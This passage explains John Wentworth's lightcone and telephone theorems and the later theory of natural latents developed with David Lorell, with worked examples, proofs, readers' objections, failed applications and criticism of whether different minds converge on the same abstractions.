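One reader thought the theorem was obvious, because if two sets of variables are so far apart that only the starting state could have affected both, they have nothing else in common. Wentworth agreed that this was the whole idea, but said it had been much less obvious before he knew what to look for.

The same reader had a more serious doubt. A good abstraction lets people ignore a lot of information that could have mattered but in practice is only noise, whereas the lightcone theorem lets them ignore only information that could never have mattered. Wentworth replied that the procedure itself also destroys a lot of information about X⁰ that could have mattered, and that this is the information he wanted to discard. The reader answered that any Gibbs sampler does this, and asked why Wentworth needed the independence result.

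They also wondered how X⁰ could be said to generate the system, and gave a counterexample. Variable A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a chain of perfect copies more than 2T links long carries its value to B. B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in a fresh sample, but its value is certain given X⁰. Wentworth answered that a useful summary should do this. Rolls of a die with an unknown bias give information about one another, but they are independent given the bias. Conditioning on a particular bias changes the probabilities, and averaging over the possible biases recovers the original ones. X⁰ is like the bias, except that only distant variables are independent given X⁰. The reader understood this but still didn't see why the theorem was a foundation for a theory of abstraction.

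Soares's windows also remain a problem. Windows resemble one another largely because they share causes, such as building standards and human height. If the graph includes a common cause with an arrow to each window, every window is two links from every other, and the theorem separates them only for T = 1. If the graph omits the cause, every window is adjacent to every other, and the theorem doesn't separate them at all. The theorem therefore works best for something like a block of metal, where influence has to pass through many small pieces in turn. *Contrapositive Natural Abstraction*, a later project note, still agrees with Soares that no theory of abstraction covers finite examples. Its author proposed looking for a limit on how much two models' abstractions can differ, given how accurate the models are and how much computation they use, but later moved on to other research.

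### Distance and boundaries as free choices

Another reader objected that the theorem groups variables by distance alone and ignores the detailed structure of the world. It applies to any regions at least 2T links apart, so it would treat a region drawn around half of a gear and a piece of the table beneath it exactly like one drawn around the whole gear. The reader argued that if different people can draw the boundaries wherever they like, they have no reason to arrive at the same abstractions.

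The reader soon noticed a possible answer, that the choice of boundaries might not affect Λ. The exact Λ doesn't depend on regions, since its definition uses only the graph, the schedule of redraws and T. Boundaries are needed when someone approximates Λ by adding up large regions. Wentworth hoped that different boundaries would then give approximately the same result, at least when T is large enough, but he had no proof.

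The number of links is a more awkward measure of distance because it depends on how finely the system is divided into variables. Splitting every variable in a row into ten thinner slices puts the same two points ten times as many links apart, so the same physical distance requires a T about ten times as large. A link also counts as one step whether it is nearly perfect or almost pure noise, so a telephone cable and a brick wall could have the same length in the graph, although a voice gets through only the cable.

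As a result, the theorem can greatly overstate the distance at which two things stop affecting each other. In the row of copied bits, two bits 20 places apart share only 0.0001 bits of mutual information before conditioning on X⁰, so for T = 10 conditioning removes very little. Another reader noted that physicists who study large quantum systems have similar results. Correlations are exactly zero outside a light cone, but they are also almost zero just inside its edge, because disturbances usually travel more slowly than the maximum speed. These physicists can also describe how the front spreads over long times, while Wentworth's theorem gives only the outer limit.

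A fixed graph is also an awkward way to represent things that move. One reader pointed out that people move around and change neighbours, while the procedure copies the same graph in every round. The rounds are not moments of physical time, so a model could give each variable a separate copy for each moment. But the reader also asked what makes "Alice now" and "Alice a minute later" the same object. Being the same kind of thing and directly connected isn't enough, since Alice and her newborn child also meet both conditions.

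Wentworth said that Λ was "conceptually just the whole bag of abstractions" at a given scale, and that he had a separate account of how to divide it into individual abstractions.

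## 2023 to 2026: natural latents in place of distance

Distance in the lightcone theorem is still the number of links in a graph, which suits a block of metal better than the word "oak". A gardener who has studied one oak closely can predict a lot about an oak on another continent because the two trees inherited similar genes, even though no layers of air or soil carried information between them. As with Soares's windows, "far away" means very little for things that are alike because they share a cause.

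A definition that covered oaks would have to work without a graph and for the finite number of oaks that exist. It would also have to tolerate error, since no single oak reveals everything that oaks have in common. In *The Plan* (2024), a yearly account of his research, Wentworth wrote that poor handling of approximation had been the biggest weakness of his mathematics before natural latents.

### Minimal latents

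In December 2022, Wentworth started from how people learn words. A one-megabyte picture contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures. A rule that sorts all of them into apples and non-apples takes 2^8,000,000 bits to write down from scratch, yet toddlers learn the word after seeing one to three apples. They must have something like the category before they hear its name, and different people must have roughly the same one. A reader replied that a learner's built-in assumptions must provide nearly all of the information needed to pick out the category. Even a network with a trillion parameters can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible rules, so its design excludes almost all of them before it sees any data.

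Wentworth modelled a category as a latent variable, which is something nobody observes directly but which explains why observations resemble one another. If X_1, …, X_N describe N trees, a latent Λ has to make them independent:

P(X_1, …, X_N | Λ) = P(X_1 | Λ) · … · P(X_N | Λ).

Many useless variables pass this test. For example, a complete list of facts about every tree passes, because someone who knows the list can learn nothing more about one tree from another. So Wentworth asked for the smallest valid latent, which contains only information about the trees that every other valid latent also contains.

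For two trees, X_1 is a valid latent, since someone who knows everything about the first tree can learn nothing more about it from the second. X_2 is valid for the same reason. The smallest latent can therefore contain only information that is in both trees. Wentworth had defined abstractions as redundant information in 2022, and here redundancy follows from asking for the smallest latent. With more than two trees, all of them except one also form a valid latent, so the smallest latent must be recoverable from the rest whichever tree is missing.

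Often no natural latent exists. Two oaks share features that can't be learned from a pine, so they still depend on each other given everything that all trees have in common. Wentworth's remedy allowed each tree to depend on finitely many others, but that requires infinitely many trees. One reader suggested a hierarchy, with a latent for each species, another for each genus, and so on up to trees in general. The reader noted that the same trees could also be grouped by whose backyard they stand in, and that these groups wouldn't be enough to recover the genera.

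### The two conditions

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell published a version for finitely many variables at the end of 2023, in *Natural Latents: The Math*. A natural latent Λ over parts X_1, …, X_n satisfies two conditions.

- **Mediation:** the parts are independent given Λ. For two parts, the error is I(X_1;X_2 | Λ), the information they still share.
- **Redundancy:** leaving out any one part loses no information about Λ. The error is I(Λ;X_i | the other parts), the information that only X_i would add.

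Both errors are measured in bits, and a natural latent is exact if both are zero. The theorems also hold when the errors are small, with bounds on how far off the conclusions can be. With more than two parts, the mediation error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which the parts are independent given Λ.

A later paper by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *Natural Latents*, uses a stricter form of redundancy, in which each part alone must determine Λ. The error is then H(Λ | X_i), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X_i. Their main theorem compares two variables. Λ makes two parts independent with error ε, and Λ′ is any quantity that X_1 determines with error ε_1 and X_2 with error ε_2. In that case

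H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε + ε_1 + ε_2,

so anyone who knows Λ nearly knows Λ′ too. The proof takes two steps:

1. H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ H(Λ′ | X_1) + I(Λ′;X_1 | Λ). Seeing X_1 as well would leave at most ε_1 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, so the rest must be information that X_1 would supply.
2. I(Λ′;X_1 | Λ) ≤ I(X_1;X_2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X_2). Since X_2 nearly determines Λ′, X_1 can tell hardly more about Λ′ than it tells about X_2, and mediation limits that to ε.

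Their worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then flips it another 1,000 times. The first batch determines that majority exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average, mostly from coins that are close to fair. The flips are independent given the bias, so knowing the bias leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority on average.

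A natural latent Λ can play either role in the theorem, so it is both the smallest variable that makes the parts independent and the largest that each part determines. This gives a result about two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X_1 and X_2 and each use a latent to explain the connection between the two variables. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever he chose, exactly when hers is natural. If it isn't, Bob might have used X_1 or X_2 itself as his latent, and at least one of those wouldn't determine Alice's.

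The 2020 definition left open whether different minds would choose the same summary, and this result partly answers that question. Alice and Bob must still agree on how to divide their observations into X_1 and X_2. There is also no comparable bound when their predictions differ slightly.

Resampling now appears only in a conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell suspect that if an approximate natural latent exists, then redrawing every part once, each from its distribution given the others, yields parts that are themselves an approximate natural latent. A single round of resampling would then replace an endless process, but they had no proof in 2023.

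### The string tree under both definitions

The tree of strings, in which each string is the template for two new ones, allows a direct comparison. Original lengths again vary by about 10 millimetres, and each cut is off by about 1 millimetre. Any very late layer can be divided into two halves, the descendants of the first copy and the descendants of the second. What do the two halves have in common?

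The telephone theorem's summary is the average length of the whole layer. The obvious candidate for a natural latent is the length of the original string. It satisfies mediation exactly, because the two halves of the layer are connected only through it, but it satisfies redundancy only roughly. The average of either half measures the original length with an error of about 1.4 millimetres, and averaging both halves reduces the error to about 1 millimetre. Measuring the second half after the first therefore adds 0.49 bits of information about the original length.

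Adding more layers doesn't reduce this error. Every string in a half has the error of the single copy it came from, so averaging can't remove it. The averages of the two halves therefore keep differing by about 2 millimetres, while the averages of neighbouring layers get closer and closer.

The exact average of the layer fails both conditions completely. Anyone who knows it can work out the average of one half from the average of the other, so knowing it makes the halves more dependent. Neither half alone gives the exact average. *Natural Latents: The Math* describes the same problem with a die. Given the exact frequencies in a long series of rolls, anyone who has seen all but one can work out the last.

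This can be fixed by replacing the average with a random length drawn from the posterior over the original length given the whole layer, which amounts to adding about 1 millimetre of noise to the average. The random length has the same statistical relation to the strings as the original length, so its errors are the same.

| Candidate for the natural latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, for the worse half |
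|---|---|---|
| Length of the original string | 0 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Exact average of the layer | unlimited | unlimited |
| Blurred average of the layer | 0 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Whether the first half is longer than normal on average | 1.55 bits | 0.20 bits |
| A constant | 2.34 bits | 0 bits |

The halves share 2.34 bits of information, and a constant explains none of it. Recording only whether the first half is longer than normal makes redundancy easier to satisfy but leaves most of the shared information unexplained. No variable that makes the halves exactly independent has a lower total redundancy error than the original length.

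No variable can bring both errors to zero here, because when every combination of values is possible, as with bell-curve noise, an exact natural latent exists only if the parts are already independent. The telephone theorem's exact constraints have the same limitation.

A second measurement as good as the first always adds about half a bit, so an error of that size doesn't make the concept a bad one. The temperature of a gas has a similar error when the parts are two equal chunks of gas, however large they are. The half bit matters only relative to how much information the parts share. If original lengths varied by 10 metres instead of 10 millimetres, the two halves would share about 12 bits and the error would still be half a bit.

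### When a telephone summary is a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists between two parts if and only if the parts satisfy a deterministic constraint f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) and are independent given the shared value. The telephone theorem involves the same kind of constraint but doesn't require this independence. Its summary has to keep all the information a layer carries about M_0, but two layers can share any amount of other information.

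In the four-word game, the length of the word satisfies redundancy exactly, because every whisper preserves it. But the first letter also matches 90% of the time from one whisper to the next, which gives a mediation error of 0.531 bits. Between the original word and the twentieth whisper, the error is only 0.0001 bits. The length is therefore a poor natural latent across one whisper but an excellent one across twenty. Wentworth and Lorell call the general pattern timescale separation. A Markov chain has it if, after some number of steps, one component of the state has almost certainly stayed the same and the rest is nearly independent of its starting value.

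This also covers the plateaus that the infinite limit leaves out. If listeners also get the length wrong once in a million whispers, the length still has a redundancy error of only 0.011 bits between the original word and the thousandth whisper, and practically no mediation error. Across a million whispers, its redundancy error rises to 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit.

The layers of the string tree are at the other extreme. Layer 10 contains 1,024 strings, and in every later layer the average length of each string's descendants is within about a millimetre of that string's own length. Layer 10 and a very late layer therefore share about 1,000 bits of information besides their averages. The average is an excellent summary of the information in either layer about the original string, but the two layers are still far from independent given the average.

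A natural latent can also contain information unrelated to M_0, such as the "please" that the fifth player added on a whim. The telephone summary leaves it out, but a natural latent between later whispers has to include it because they share it.

Telephone summaries always exist, because the posterior does, but natural latents often don't. For example, two flips of a coin with an unknown bias have no good natural latent. The first flip gives 0.28 bits of information about the bias and the second adds 0.20, so most of what either flip reveals is not redundant. One reader worried that requiring redundancy allows only universal generalisations, since nobody could learn an average difference in personality between men and women by meeting one of each.

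For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell advise treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two parts, because half the rolls give a reasonable estimate of the bias and a single roll doesn't. Their error bound also grows with the number of parts, so two large parts usually give a better guarantee than 1,000 small ones.

Natural latents can be large. The list of a million perfectly copied bits is an exact natural latent between any two layers, so the new definition, like the old one, doesn't imply that abstractions have few dimensions.

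### The theorem's standing in 2024 and 2025

At the end of 2025, Wentworth still listed the telephone theorem in *The Plan* (2025) among the results "nailed down to varying extents". He summarised it as the claim that information which travels a nontrivial time or distance must be approximately conserved. This is weaker than his 2021 claim that anything not conserved perfectly is lost, and it also makes sense at finite distances.

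He then restated the idea in terms of natural latents. Information that travels must be present in many places or at many times, as the energy of a gas is. If those places are also independent of one another given that information, then it is all the information that travels. The telephone theorem alone can't establish that a conserved quantity such as energy is all of it, because there might be other conserved quantities.

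He argued that natural latents might be the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, but in 2025 he was mainly looking for the next one. Natural latents determine which information a good summary must contain, but they reveal much less about how to represent it or about the laws that connect one summary with another. They also don't provide a way to fill in the details. Someone who knows the temperature and pressure of a gas can't easily generate a realistic state for one small region, because they would first need a realistic state for its boundary.

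Wentworth also suggested a new use for the theorem, in studying neural networks. A lot of low-level activity in a network carries out some higher-level logic, so conserved information inside the network might reveal that logic. He added that this doesn't address his central question of how a network comes to represent the structure of the world outside it.

Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months around the start of 2024 on an image editor that was supposed to let users make edits, such as moving one person's head, by changing natural latents inside an image-generating network. It didn't work well, and Wentworth wrote in the 2024 edition of *The Plan* that the project had taught them little and been a "pretty major mistake". Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable. No one had yet found a practical abstraction with either definition,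 though these failures don't count against the theorems, which are mathematical.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes an easier way to search for natural latents. The method looks for a variable with as little entropy as possible whose mutual information with each part, summed over the parts, is as large as possible. This is close to the 2020 idea of discarding information while keeping predictive power, but it defines predictive power as a specific quantity that a computer can maximise.

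### Criticism of convergence

Jenner and colleagues had separated the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant or conserved information describes those abstractions well. People often conflate the two. Most of the later criticism is about the first claim. The 2024 essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar.

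Its main example is a game on a board of 36 black and white pixels. One player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and another for black pixels in the middle and white ones around the edge. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "middle" and "edge". The two players have the same world and the same senses, and differ only in their goals.

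Wentworth replied that a failure to converge because of different goals would be one of the clearest refutations of his hypothesis, but only if the systems had fairly general capabilities. He expects narrower systems to use different subsets of a common stock of abstractions. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for instance, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew.

The game provides little evidence about the mathematics. The board starts with random pixels, so one part of it gives no information about any other, and neither the telephone theorem nor natural latents would pick out any region of it. The players' concepts come from their scoring rules. If many human concepts arise in a similar way, information at a distance describes only some of what people mean by abstraction.

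A reader of Wentworth's 2025 update had a different complaint, that he was trying to explain too much at once. Natural latents treat a particular rigid object and a kind of thing, such as "tree", alike, but the two seemed importantly different to this reader. The reader thought Wentworth should study particular words in detail before generalising. They saw little progress so far, though they admitted they had not followed the recent work closely.

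### What distance still explains

Natural latents are defined without reference to distance, but the definition doesn't explain why the world should contain them. For physical systems, Wentworth's explanation still relies on locality. If each part interacts only with its neighbours, information can reach many parts only by travelling through many layers. By the telephone theorem, nearly all of those layers must conserve the information, so each of these holds its own copy, which makes the information redundant. Wentworth has never turned this argument into a complete proof.

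Conservation also remains useful for finding natural latents. In a gas, the obvious candidates are the quantities that collisions can't change, and a researcher can then check whether distant chunks of the gas are independent given those quantities. Conservation doesn't help find a natural latent for oaks, whose shared features come from their ancestors.

Distance still matters when choosing the parts. A cube of air one micrometre across contains about 25 million molecules, enough to give the temperature to within about 0.05 degrees, so even tiny chunks satisfy redundancy well. But chunks that touch have also just exchanged molecules and momentum across their shared face, which correlates them in ways the temperature doesn't account for. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect independence only between chunks that are "not too close together spatially". Their definition sets no minimum gap,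 but chunks that are too close have a larger mediation error.
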